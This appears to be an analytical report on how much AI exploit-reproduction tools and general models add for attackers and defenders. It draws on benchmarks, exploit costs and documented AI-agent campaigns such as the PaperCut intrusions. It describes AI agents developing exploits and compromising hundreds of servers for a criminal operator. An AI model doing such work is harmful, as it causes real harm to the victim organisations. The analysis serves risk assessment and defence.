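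*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past memory errors from 188 open-source projects. An agent receives a description of the flaw and the vulnerable code, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. CyberGym therefore tests whether an agent can produce a PoC, not whether it could take control of anything. The best result in the original paper was 22 per cent, by GPT-5. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai reported 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, higher than its results for two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

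Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged CyberGym essentially exhausted as a test by June, with little room left for higher scores, partly because about 5 per cent of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. For open-source programs like those in CyberGym, a tool that only turns a description of a flaw into a crash now adds little to a model that anyone can download.

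CyberGym, however, gives the agent a vulnerable program that is already built and running. Building one by hand is slow, and CVE-GENIE automates that stage. An attacker without the patience or knowledge to install an old version of a complicated program could save time with such a tool, even if their model scored 100 per cent on CyberGym.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also found that agents sometimes triggered a different flaw from the one they were meant to reproduce. These accidental results included ten zero-days and 17 cases where the original fix was incomplete. A reproduction tool may therefore occasionally show its user a flaw that the maintainers do not know about, so an estimate of its coverage based only on published flaws will be slightly too low.

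ExploitBench gives an agent a description of a flaw and its fix, then measures how far the agent gets in exploiting the flaw. Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 steps, from running the faulty line of code, through a crash and partial control of memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. Chrome's usual protections for V8 stay on. In May 2026, each of the eight publicly available models crashed V8 with between five and 27 of the 41 flaws, but none completed the last step in the main test. Mythos Preview completed it for 18 flaws.

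GPT-5.5 caused crashes with 27 flaws and Mythos Preview with 37, so the crash count alone would have made them look fairly close. The difference is much larger for an attacker, because GPT-5.5 would have given him a collection of crashes. Z.ai's August tests placed GLM-5.3 third on ExploitBench, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its predecessor, GLM 5.1, caused crashes with 13 flaws in May but did not complete an exploit.

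A third benchmark, *ExploitGym*, covers only the step from a PoC to an exploit. The agent receives an input that triggers one of 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, and must produce a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reported 105 successes out of 869 for that model. That is 12 per cent, close to the 13 per cent that GPT-5.5 had scored a few months before.

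The best closed models have moved well ahead since then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives the model's ExploitGym score as 48.5 per cent, up from 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws are exploitable with the standard protections off. If OpenAI ran the test with those protections off, GPT-6 Cyber exploited roughly three quarters of the exploitable flaws.

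### The price of an exploit in 2026

The recent studies allow an estimate of what an attacker without a specialised reproduction tool would pay for an exploit. In ExploitBench, an average attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 that Mythos Preview exploited.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) reports the cost for a much larger set of flaws. An automated system found and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let a local user gain full control, and wrote patches for them, for $1.2 million. The average of about $1,270 per flaw includes discovery and patching, which a reproduction tool would not do.

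| Source | Model | Target | Successes | Computing cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Mythos Preview | Windows kernel | 8 of 21 flaws | $1,960 |
| Lee and Brumley | Mythos Preview | V8 | 18 of 41 flaws | about $1,400 |
| Ament and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Firefox | 6 of 6 versions | about $1,000, without preparation |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Linux kernel | 948 flaws | about $1,270, with discovery and patches |

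All four figures lie between $1,000 and $2,000, although the targets and models differ. The V8 figure can be compared directly with Google's $10,000 bounty because both cover the same flaws, and it is about a seventh of the bounty. An attacker who already has such a model would save at most about $2,000 per exploit by using another tool, even if that tool cost nothing to run. CVE-GENIE's cost of a few dollars per flaw is not a fair comparison, because most of its successes were in libraries and web applications, which are much easier targets than a browser or an operating system.

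### Whether the model or the tool does the work

Researchers could read these results as a sign that specialised reproduction tools hardly matter any more. If a strong general model can already do what the tool's developers spent months building, publishing the tool gives attackers very little. In 2025, by contrast, CVE-GENIE succeeded on flaws where a plain o3 agent failed completely.

Several results support this reading. Xiao and colleagues gave the models in the Windows test little more than a command line, a text editor and standard analysis programs. Anthropic had earlier repeated one Firefox experiment with two of its models. Opus 4.6 produced an exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Bot Mutiny notes that in OpenAI's Linux work, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 with the same research software. Changing only the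 model multiplied the number of exploits by almost six.

Lee and Brumley also changed the surrounding software. Running GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own programming agent instead of their simple test program raised the number of completed exploits from none to one. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview raised it from none to 18.

The tools' advantage may have shrunk even further in DeFi. Anthropic built a benchmark from 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model sees a program's code and must find and exploit the flaw without the record of the theft that TracExp and TxRay require. Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability that Anthropic tested, according to Epoch AI. Its training data probably included explanations of some of these thefts, so the result may not hold for new vulnerabilities.

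The opposite reading is that a finished tool still helps people who could not build one. The strongest models are not sold openly, and people using weaker ones may gain more from the surrounding software. Someone also has to prepare the vulnerable program, run many attempts, and reject false successes. In all these studies, experts did that preparation. ExploitBench provides nine ready-built copies of V8 for each flaw, and Ament and colleagues' $100,000 shows how much work can precede a $1,000 attack. Xiao and colleagues write that automated N-day exploits had probably been possible for a while, given enough time and good enough surrounding software.

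Better surrounding software can also cut costs without producing many more exploits. In Lee and Brumley's test, OpenAI's programming agent reduced the average cost of a GPT-5.5 attempt from $51 to $10, while the number of complete exploits barely changed. With the agent, the model also gained partial control of memory using 20 flaws, up from 13. These improvements would matter to an attacker working through hundreds of flaws.

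A tool built for one model does not always suit another. Lee and Brumley tried sending the models reminders, for example to test their work so far or to continue after stopping early. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained partial control of memory with 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell from 16 to eight. Part of Gemini's decline came from connection failures that ended attempts early. Even so, an attacker who put a new model into a pipeline from 2025 could not assume that both would perform at their best.

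The first reading seems right for attackers who can already set up an agent and recognise a false success. A published pipeline probably saves them some hours and some computing costs. A larger effect on beginners is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because none of these studies compared beginners with and without such a tool.

A developer could help estimate what the tool adds by running it and a plain agent on the same current open-weight model, with equal budgets, on flaws published after the model's training ended. Neither should receive a ready-built copy of the vulnerable software, and many of the flaws should have no public proof of concept, since attackers have the fewest alternatives in those cases. If the plain agent came close to the tool's results, the tool would add little for anyone able to run that agent.

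For the second experiment, researchers could recruit both security specialists and programmers without security training, give everyone the same model, and randomly assign the reproduction tool to half of each group. They would then record the hours and money each person spent, and how many flaws each one reproduced or exploited on isolated machines. If general models have made the tool unnecessary, the tool should make little difference in either group. If it replaces skill, the programmers without security training should gain far more from it than the specialists.

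A trial with people would be slow and expensive, but most developers could afford to compare the tool with a plain agent before publishing, since CVE-GENIE's full run appears to have cost little. They would need to repeat the comparison whenever a much stronger open-weight model appeared, because a tool that seemed to add dangerous capability to the old model might add almost nothing to the new one.

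## Checking the estimate against real attacks

Records of real attacks can show whether attackers have done what laboratory tests indicate they could do with a reproduction tool. For each attack, an assessor needs to know where the exploit came from. An attack that used a published research tool such as CVE-GENIE would be direct evidence against releasing similar tools. An attack that used a general-purpose AI model suggests that attackers already have a good alternative, which lowers a research tool's marginal uplift. If the attacker copied a PoC posted online, the case shows the effect of publishing one exploit, which may differ from the effect of publishing a tool that makes many.

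### The PaperCut campaign

Schools, companies and public bodies use PaperCut to manage printing. On 31 August 2026 an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, set AI agents to work on two of its flaws. By the afternoon of 2 September they had broken into at least 440 PaperCut servers in 48 countries, according to GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of sensors. GreyNoise identified 395 of the organisations that ran the servers. Almost half of the servers belonged to educational institutions, probably because they make up much of PaperCut's market.

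GreyNoise published a timeline detailed enough to compare with the laboratory results:

| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The attacker downloads PaperCut's advisory and copies of the program from before and after the fix, then searches for public exploits |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | Comparison of the two versions and development of exploits |
| 1 hour 50 minutes | The attacker has a private test network with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
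| 3 hours 55 minutes | First code run on a victim's server, in Australia |
| 6 hours 15 minutes | Full control of that victim's Windows network |
| 17 hours 45 minutes | The full campaign begins, reaching 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in an hour |
| 49 hours | Last recorded break-in |

Published accounts disagree about whether the flaws were already public, though each description fits a different attack. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days*, treats them as unknown, while The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) calls them recently disclosed.

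The company behind PaperCut first heard of a break-in on the morning of 27 August, Australian time. Its chief executive explains in *Behind the scenes* (2026) that staff first suspected an old flaw on an unpatched server. The logs did not match any flaw they knew, and by midday they were treating it as a zero-day. The Dutch government's cyber security centre, NCSC (2026), also says attackers were using the flaw before any update existed.

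According to the update history in its *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026), PaperCut released the first emergency patch at 02:10 on 28 August, eastern Australian time (the afternoon of 27 August UTC). The AI campaign began almost four days later, and the attacker started by downloading the advisory and the patched program. The flaws were therefore N-days for this attacker, who was reproducing them from public records.

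Administrators had less chance to protect themselves than that suggests. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) warned that neither of the first two emergency patches gave full protection. PaperCut released the third at 08:22 UTC on 1 September, eight minutes before the full campaign began. Some victims may have patched promptly and still been exposed.

Accounts also differ on which AI models the attacker used. The Hacker News describes agents powered by both OpenAI Codex and a DeepSeek model, which could suggest that an OpenAI model was used in the attack. GreyNoise specifies that Codex was only the harness, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files, and that the model came from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models. OpenAI's controls on its own models therefore did not affect which tasks the agents would carry out.

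### What the AI contributed

In *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a second security company, Blackpoint Cyber, describes finding the same attacker in a different way, while investigating a break-in. Its analysts found that the attacker had left a directory of working files open to the internet. The files included notes in which an AI assistant recorded what it had finished, what had failed and what to try next.

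According to these notes, the assistant compared the patched and unpatched programs, reproduced the attack on the private test network, and then built software to run it against many servers. In one file from 1 September, it also sorted 291 unsuccessful targets by what had gone wrong, so that the next attempt could deal with each problem separately. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that the AI mainly reduced the human effort needed, and that the exploit technique was not new.

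A person still directed the work. The notes mention a user who asked for particular results and interrupted a long scan, and GreyNoise's timeline shows that the agent stopped at one point to ask permission to continue. But his control was imperfect. He told the agents to avoid 28 countries, yet GreyNoise's figures include 20 compromised servers in eight of them.

Breaking into a server was also only the first part of an intrusion. GreyNoise recorded full control of the organisation's network for just 12 victims, which took the attacker between five and 144 minutes. The agents had also given him access to many other victims that he had not yet followed up.

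The laboratory tests left open whether attackers still need a specialised tool to set up the vulnerable software. In the PaperCut campaign, a general programming agent and its user obtained the two versions, unpacked them and had a test server running in under two hours. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested on web software in 2025 usually failed at this setup step.

The attacker already knew how to choose targets and what to do after a break-in. GreyNoise had been watching attacks from the same internet address since early July, against products from at least five other makers, and the list of countries to avoid came from previous campaigns. The case therefore doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same, and it is weak evidence of how much a tool would help one.

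It also does not prove that the model could have written the exploits from the patch alone. Rapid7 had published a technical explanation of the flaws on 28 August. By 31 August it had also noted a module for them in Metasploit, a public collection of attack code that security testers and criminals both use. The agent searched for such material at the start. There is good evidence that it did its own comparison and testing, but the published timeline does not show how much the public explanations shortened the work.

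PaperCut's history gives some idea of what would have happened without AI. Another flaw in the program became public in 2023, and PaperCut says much of the damage came after the details were out, when more groups began attacking. Rapid7 notes that these included ransomware gangs. A large second wave of attacks was therefore likely in 2026 whether or not anyone used AI agents.

The agents' speed also probably mattered less than the labour they saved, which let one operator pursue hundreds of organisations at once. The attacker started almost four days after the first patch, then needed four hours to break into a victim's server. If he had spent two more days writing the exploit by hand, he would still have found exposed servers, since PaperCut reported continuing attacks on unpatched ones on 10 September.

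### Other attackers using general models

In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a similar development, with attackers moving from simple prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work together. Riley (2026) reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that one of these frameworks analysed security patches and turned them into exploits without a person taking part, which is exploit reproduction in the strict sense.

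Press accounts differ on how far the framework went. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, describes a framework designed to generate exploits, which doesn't establish that it ever reached a victim. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports actual attacks, and Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, also reports that the agent launched the exploits it wrote. The claim that the framework was used in attacks therefore has more support. The PaperCut record is much more useful for judging scale or speed, because two companies documented the same campaign separately and one of them published the times.

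Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), presents the shift to autonomous attacks alongside a Google product that defends against them. GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber sell security services, so commercial interest may also affect what they emphasize, though it is less likely to affect their timestamps.

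Other attackers have used AI with exploits that were already public. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an agent that ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The agent looked for weaknesses in its targets, downloaded public exploit code and tried it. An attacker who works this way doesn't need a reproduction tool if someone has already posted a usable exploit.

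The North Korean group APT45 took a more methodical approach. According to The Next Web's report on Google's research, the group sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVE entries and check proof-of-concept exploits. This is close to what CVE-GENIE does, and the group apparently managed it with a general model. The report describes the group building a stock of exploits but does not connect them to particular break-ins.

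### React2Shell and the public PoC

The React2Shell flaw shows how quickly human attackers move. It let anyone run code on an affected server without logging in. The developers of React, a widely used library for building websites, announced the flaw and a fix on 3 December 2025. In *China-nexus cyber threat groups rapidly exploit React2Shell vulnerability* (2025), Amazon reported attempts to exploit it within hours of the announcement, including by groups linked to China.

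Many of those early attempts relied on public PoCs that did not work. Amazon's decoy servers recorded one attacker adjusting and resending requests for nearly an hour. A security researcher's working PoC became public the next day, and wider attacks followed within hours.

The rapid spread after 4 December suggests that publishing a working PoC helped many attackers who had not managed to write one. But the first groups had started before that PoC existed, and some of them might soon have succeeded on their own. The hour of trial and error is the kind of work that the PaperCut attacker later gave to an agent, so a missing or faulty PoC would probably delay attackers less today than in 2025.

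The recorded cases differ both in where the exploit came from and in what a general AI model did:

| Case | Source of the exploit | Part played by a general AI model |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut, first break-ins | Attackers who knew the flaws before the maker did | Unknown |
| PaperCut, from 31 August | Comparison of program versions, with public explanations available | Helped develop the exploits and ran the campaign |
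| Framework reported by Google | Security patches | Wrote the exploits and, by most accounts, launched them |
| Agent examined by Unit 42 | Public exploit code | Found the code and tried it on targets |
| APT45 | CVE entries and PoCs | Analysed flaws and checked exploits |
| React2Shell | Public PoCs and attackers' own work | Not established |

### What the statistics measure

Individual cases can't show whether publishing exploits leads to more attacks overall, but *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) gives some guidance. Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Attacks on PaperCut went through the same two phases, with a limited number of early break-ins and then hundreds. However, the study measures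 the effect of disclosure as a whole, which includes a patch, a description and sometimes an exploit.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) made a more useful comparison in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, between flaws disclosed to everyone at once and flaws disclosed through a more restricted channel. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner and spread to more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. If reproduction tools have a similar effect, most of the harm would fall on organisations that would have installed the patch in time if attacks had started later. Both studies predate AI agents, so their evidence for this is only suggestive.

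Time-to-exploit figures are more recent and much more widely quoted. They measure the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack, which may come before the fix. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), Google's Mandiant put the average at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023. AI agents cannot have caused that fall, because they could barely exploit known flaws by the end of 2023.

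Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is now measurably changing the pace of exploitation. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, found in its *State of Exploitation 2026* that for about 29 per cent of the flaws it added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, attacks began on or before the day the CVE entry appeared.

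These early attacks are the least likely to have resulted from a reproduction tool. Mandiant counted 138 exploited flaws for 2023, 97 of which attackers had used as zero-days. A tool that starts from a CVE entry or a patch would have been useless to the first attackers in those cases.

Time-to-exploit counts only the first attack, and a reproduction tool mainly helps the attackers who come later. PaperCut would count as a flaw that attackers exploited before the fix. The 440 servers compromised after the fix would not change the figure, although those were the attacks that involved reproduction. Reproduction tools could therefore still help attackers even when the average time-to-exploit is very short. To detect that effect, researchers would need to count how many separate attackers use each flaw in the weeks after a patch, and how many victims they reach.

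### Why the figures do not settle causation

Even a good count of later attacks would not show whether the PoC caused them. A flaw that gives full control of a popular program attracts both researchers, who want to publish a PoC, and attackers, who want to exploit the flaw. Such flaws would draw many attacks even if the PoC had no effect. React2Shell was this sort of flaw, and the early attempts show that attackers did not wait for a working PoC.

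News of an attack can also lead researchers to study the flaw and publish what they find. With PaperCut, the first break-ins came before the advisory, the technical explanations and the Metasploit module. All of these appeared within five days, along with several patches. Separating their effects would take many similar flaws with different publication dates, because no statistical method could do it from a single case.

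Attack counts also depend on which incidents investigators have discovered. Google cautions in its review of zero-days exploited in 2025 that its numbers may not cover every case and may change as past incidents are found. Defenders can use a public PoC to work out what an attack looks like in their logs, which makes past incidents easier to find. The recorded number of attacks may therefore rise after publication partly because people have learned to recognise them.

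For these reasons, comparing flaws with and without public PoCs would probably overstate the harm of publication. It would also miss some harm, because an attacker who uses a public PoC carefully against a few targets may never appear in the data.

### No research tool in the record

No account cited here mentions an attacker using a released academic reproduction system. The absence is most informative in the PaperCut case, because GreyNoise listed the attacker's collection of public hacking tools. Its 25 entries include two PoCs for a 2023 flaw in unrelated backup software. The attacker was willing to collect published code, even for a three-year-old flaw, but the collection did not include CVE-GENIE or anything like it.

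CVE-GENIE would have been of little use to him. It requires public source code, and PaperCut is a commercial product whose program files he had to unpack and compare. He also had a general programming agent that could do the job. His choice is consistent with the estimate that a research tool gives little help to a capable attacker who can already run agents.

The absence of other cases is weaker evidence, because investigators rarely find out how an attacker wrote an exploit. A victim's logs show the requests that reached the server, and those would look the same whether a person, a general model or CVE-GENIE had produced them. Blackpoint Cyber learned about the AI's role because the attacker left a directory open. Unit 42 got similar access when the agent it was studying started a file server in its own home directory. The known cases come disproportionately from careless attackers, and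 a more careful one could have used a research tool without anyone noticing. Attackers could also have copied a published system's design into their own software, which would be even harder to trace.

The record so far suggests that releasing these tools has not caused a large and obvious wave of attacks. CVE-GENIE's code has been available since 2025, and the documented campaigns of 2026 used other methods. An assessor can give this some weight when judging a tool with limits similar to CVE-GENIE's, but should give it very little when judging one that handles commercial software or runs reliably on an open-weight model, because attackers have not yet had the chance to use such a tool.

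## Estimating what defenders gain

People who publish reproduction tools say defenders can use them to explain attacks sooner, test fixes, write detection rules, decide which flaws to fix first, and build better defensive software. An assessor should measure these gains the same way as gains to attackers, by how much the tool adds to what people could already do. Defenders must also be able to act on the result, because an explanation of a theft is of little use to an operator who can't stop the next one.

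### What a faster explanation would have done for Balancer

Wang and colleagues' main example of why speed matters is the theft from Balancer on 3 November 2025. They count 2 hours and 44 minutes from the first malicious transactions, at 07:46 UTC, to a correct explanation. That end point matches when Certora, a security firm that had reviewed some of Balancer's code in 2022, identified the rounding error. But according to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), Balancer's own team learned the cause only when they contacted the firm at 12:15 UTC, about four and a half hours after the first malicious transactions. A faster tool would not have shortened the last hour and three quarters of that delay, because Certora had already found the answer by then.

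Wrong explanations lasted even longer. At 13:04 UTC, The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025) reported that the data firm Nansen blamed a faulty access check. *Explained*, an account of the theft by the security company Halborn, still gives access control as the main cause and treats the rounding error as a preparatory step. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) supports Certora's finding. A developer who relied on Halborn's account would inspect the wrong function.

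TxRay failed on Balancer in its historical test, and even a successful run would probably not have saved the stolen money. Rekt's *Balancer* puts the first public alert almost half an hour after the theft began, and TxRay has typically needed about 45 minutes to get from such an alert to an explanation. A successful run might therefore have produced an answer by 09:00 UTC, 90 minutes before Certora, but the main theft was over by then. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, say it took under 30 minutes, while Rekt says just over an hour. The first copycat had also struck, 53 minutes after the original attack and nearly two hours before Certora found the cause, so at least one attacker did not need the explanation.

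The fastest defenses did not require knowing the cause of the attack. About 20 minutes after the first alert, Balancer froze every affected pool of funds that it could still pause. Some older pools were past the deadline for pausing, and knowing the cause would not have changed that. The operators of Berachain, a blockchain with an exchange based on Balancer's code, halted their whole network about two hours into the attack. SecurityWeek reports that the rapid response reduced total losses by more than $20 million.

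The explanation was more useful after the attack. Bankless' *Unpacking the Balancer v2 Exploit Fallout* counts 27 projects built on copies of Balancer's code, and copycat attacks were still happening a week later. Operators of those projects who could pause their programs or move the money had time to use a correct explanation. Certora also used its finding to confirm that Balancer's newer version did not have the flaw, and it named two general tests that would have caught the error in its 2022 review. Those tests would be just as valuable if the explanation had taken a day to produce.

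### TxRay's live run

Wang and colleagues measured TxRay's speed on new thefts by running it for 62 days, from 1 December 2025 to 31 January 2026. A program collected transaction identifiers from security analysts' posts on X and forwarded them without the accompanying text. TxRay therefore still relied on someone else to notice each theft. It received 24 alerts, correctly rejected four as outside its scope, and correctly explained 17 of the other 20 thefts. The median time to a PoC was 59 minutes.

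In 13 cases, the first alert gave no cause and an expert later posted the correct one. TxRay finished before the expert in ten of these cases, but only eight of those ten answers were correct. Experts finished first in the other three cases, by at most 15 minutes. Wang and colleagues report a median lead of 192 minutes for the eight correct answers, but the times they list for those cases give a median of about 169 minutes.

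A lead of nearly three hours could matter a great deal, but its value depends on the theft. The two longest leads, 57 and 13 hours, were on thefts of $18,000 and $45,000, which experts may have had little reason to hurry over. The most useful lead was probably the one of almost four hours on a $13.3 million theft from a service called SwapNet. TxRay got the largest theft of the period wrong, the $26.4 million taken from Truebit, which was more than 40 per cent of the money stolen in the 20 cases.

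Wang and colleagues also tested whether defenders needed all of TxRay. A single agent with the same software tools but only brief instructions correctly explained five of the 20 thefts. With much fuller instructions it explained 11, while TxRay explained 17. TxRay's design helped a good deal with a 2025 model, though stronger models may need less help, as they do when attackers use them.

### Seven hours in July 2023

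An explanation can also help the operators of similar programs before anyone attacks them. *DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects on BNB Chain, Utopia and FFIST, that thieves attacked seven hours apart in July 2023. Both projects used the same function to give away small amounts of their token. By misusing it, a thief could corrupt the balance that set the token's price and then take almost everything of value from the trading pool. Each theft took roughly $100,000.

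Cao and colleagues argue that auditors who had screened similar projects after the Utopia theft could have protected FFIST. The seven hours were just as available to anyone who wanted to copy the theft:

| Stage | FFIST's operators | Someone copying the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hear about the Utopia theft | Hear about the Utopia theft |
| 2 | Learn which function caused it | Learn how it worked, or obtain code that repeats it |
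| 3 | Recognise the same function in their own program | Find another program that has the function and holds money |
| 4 | Have a way to pause the program or move the money | Adapt the attack to the new target |
| 5 | Agree to act, and do so | Carry out the attack before the operators act |

A tool like TxRay does the second stage for both sides, and at its usual speed it would have left either of them about six hours. The third stage is easier for the operators, because they need to check only their own code. But small projects may have nobody watching the news at night, and some programs cannot be paused. The attacker needs nobody's agreement and can succeed if even one vulnerable project is slow to respond.

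DeFiScreener helps defenders with the third stage by comparing a project's code with functions that thieves have exploited before. PoCShift automates the fourth stage for an attacker by adapting old PoCs to new targets. In a test, DeFiScreener found the vulnerable code in 14 of 17 projects that had suffered repeats of earlier attacks. Cao and colleagues ran this test years after the thefts, so it shows that the warning was possible, but not that FFIST's operators would have received it and acted in time. One of their tables also dates the FFIST attack to 19 July, which would make it the first of the two, but the stages would be the same with the names reversed.

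The seven-hour gap was unusually short. In 12 of the 17 pairs, the later theft came more than two months after the earlier one. The researchers chose these pairs to test their software, so the pairs may not be typical. But they suggest that many victims of repeated attacks had plenty of time for someone to explain the earlier theft by hand, but had nobody to compare that explanation with their own code.

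Defenders can also use the attack itself to rescue funds. According to *Your Exploit is Mine* (2023), the security company BlockSec rescued about $3.8 million in 2022 by stopping a real attack, an early example of the counterattacks that the STING system automates. Of the defensive uses discussed here, only this one clearly needs working attack code, and TxRay and TracExp are usually too slow for it.

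### Proof that a fix works

Maintainers can run a PoC against the patched software to see whether it still triggers the flaw. This check is useful because emergency patches can be incomplete, as PaperCut's were.

How much an automated tool adds depends on who is testing. Lantern's maintainers already had the researcher's damaged file, so a tool that rebuilt it would have helped them little. It would help people outside the embargo more, such as a company that distributes its own version of Lantern and has to write a matching patch. It would also help maintainers who receive reports without a PoC.

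If a PoC fails on the patched version, that doesn't prove the fix is complete, because the patch may block that input but leave another way to trigger the same bug. CVE-GENIE users would also have to run the test on the patched version separately. Neither Ullah and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report maintainers using their tool to find a faulty patch.

### FORGE and detection rules

Monitoring software uses detection rules to recognize requests or events that look like an attack. A security company can write one rule and send it to thousands of customers, including those who have not installed the fix, so detection rules could be the benefit of exploit reproduction that reaches the most defenders.

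*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a system that produces detection rules along with exploits. The system gathers public information on a flaw and writes a small web application that uses the vulnerable software package. One agent plans an attack on this application, and another carries it out while monitoring software records each request, command and file access. If the attack succeeds at least partly, a final agent turns the records into detection rules for system logs and network traffic.

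A separate AI model grades each attack on four levels: no evidence of success, triggering the flaw, doing significant damage such as stealing data, and full compromise. Shaikh tested 603 flaws from CVE-GENIE's set of 841. FORGE built a working application for 424 of them. Attacks on 409 of these applications at least triggered the flaw, a success rate of 67.8 per cent across all 603 flaws. Of those 409 attacks, 295 did significant damage and another 33 achieved full compromise. The average cost was $1.50 per flaw.

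FORGE succeeded on 63 per cent of the flaws in its sample that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce, mainly because it does not have to rebuild the original program. It attacks small applications built for that purpose, which provides weaker evidence than attacking the real product. These applications have no login systems or other normal protections, and they contain data and settings chosen to make each level of success possible.

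FORGE wrote about two rules for each of 380 flaws. Shaikh tested the 392 network rules on 1,000 artificial requests representing normal web traffic, and 93.4 per cent of the rules raised no false alarms. He did not test whether they catch attacks. A rule that never matches anything would also pass his test, so the result shows only that most of the rules would not bother administrators. Also, a rule based on page addresses in the application FORGE invented may not match an attack on the real product.

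Shaikh checked whether the details in each rule appeared in the recorded attack, to see if the model had made them up. Rules from the more damaging attacks did better on this check, but only after he adjusted for the number of recorded events. If that result holds, the further a reproduced attack goes, the more useful it is to both defenders and criminals. The evidence is thin, because the adjusted difference was barely statistically significant and the check does not measure how well a rule works.

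### Too many fixes and too little time

The main objection to these benefits is that many defenders already know what they need to install but lack the time or staff to do it, and a better explanation doesn't provide either. The museum with the old copy of Lantern, for example, needed someone to update the storeroom computer. PaperCut's customers had an advisory and a detailed technical explanation within days, yet attacks on unpatched servers were continuing almost two weeks later.

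The objection is strongest against faster explanations and much weaker against detection rules, which can protect a system until it is patched. The lack of a test of FORGE's rules is therefore the most important gap in the evidence on what defenders gain.

Supporters of reproduction can argue that it helps overworked administrators choose what to fix first. Administrators now rely largely on two scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. Neither score requires anyone to try the attack. Ratings made without trying it can mislead, as Xiao and colleagues found with Microsoft's ratings of Windows flaws.

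FORGE's results allow a partial test of this reply, because Shaikh compared them with both scores:

| EPSS estimate of exploitation within 30 days | Flaws that FORGE at least triggered |
|---|---|
| below 0.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 68.0% |
| 1% to 10% | 67.7% |
| 10% or more | 62.5% |

The success rate was also about the same across CVSS severity levels. Shaikh concludes that reproduction measures something the scores do not, which could make it a useful addition to them. But the figures would be the same if reproduction were unrelated to which flaws attackers choose. To decide between these readings, researchers would need to check whether attackers were later more likely to exploit the flaws that FORGE reproduced than the ones it did not.

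Even if the first reading is right, FORGE would still leave about two thirds of the flaws on an administrator's list, and the flaws it removed would often be the wrong ones. Once FORGE had built an application, it triggered the flaw 96.5 per cent of the time, so nearly all its failures came from the building stage. An administrator who used the results to set priorities would partly be sorting flaws by programming language, because that stage failed for 74 per cent of flaws in software written in Rust and 6 per cent of those in PHP.

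A full exploit might distinguish between flaws better than a PoC does, since Mythos Preview produced far fewer exploits than PoCs in the Windows tests. An organisation could also test flaws against a copy of its own system and postpone fixing those that its settings already block. This seems the most promising form of the reply, but neither Shaikh nor Ullah and colleagues tried it. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Shaikh estimates that running FORGE on every CVE published in a year would cost about $72,000, which a security company could pay once for all its customers.

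### CVE-GENIE's list of defensive uses

Ullah and colleagues list ten tasks that could benefit from CVE-GENIE's output. They present these as possible uses and do not test them. One of the ten, combining exploits into longer chains of attack, would be at least as useful to an attacker. Evidence for the others has to come mostly from other people's work:

| Proposed use | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
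| Data for tools that find vulnerable code | DeFiScreener found 14 of 17 repeated flaws, using records that people had collected by hand |
| Finding the root cause | TxRay explained 17 of 20 new thefts, in DeFi only |
| Checking patches | CyberGym's agents exposed 17 incomplete fixes by accident |
| Writing patches | OpenAI's system patched 948 Linux flaws, which it had discovered itself |
| Detecting attacks | FORGE's rules raised few false alarms, but nobody tested them on attacks |
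| Training penetration testers, and testing code written by AI models | None in the studies cited here |

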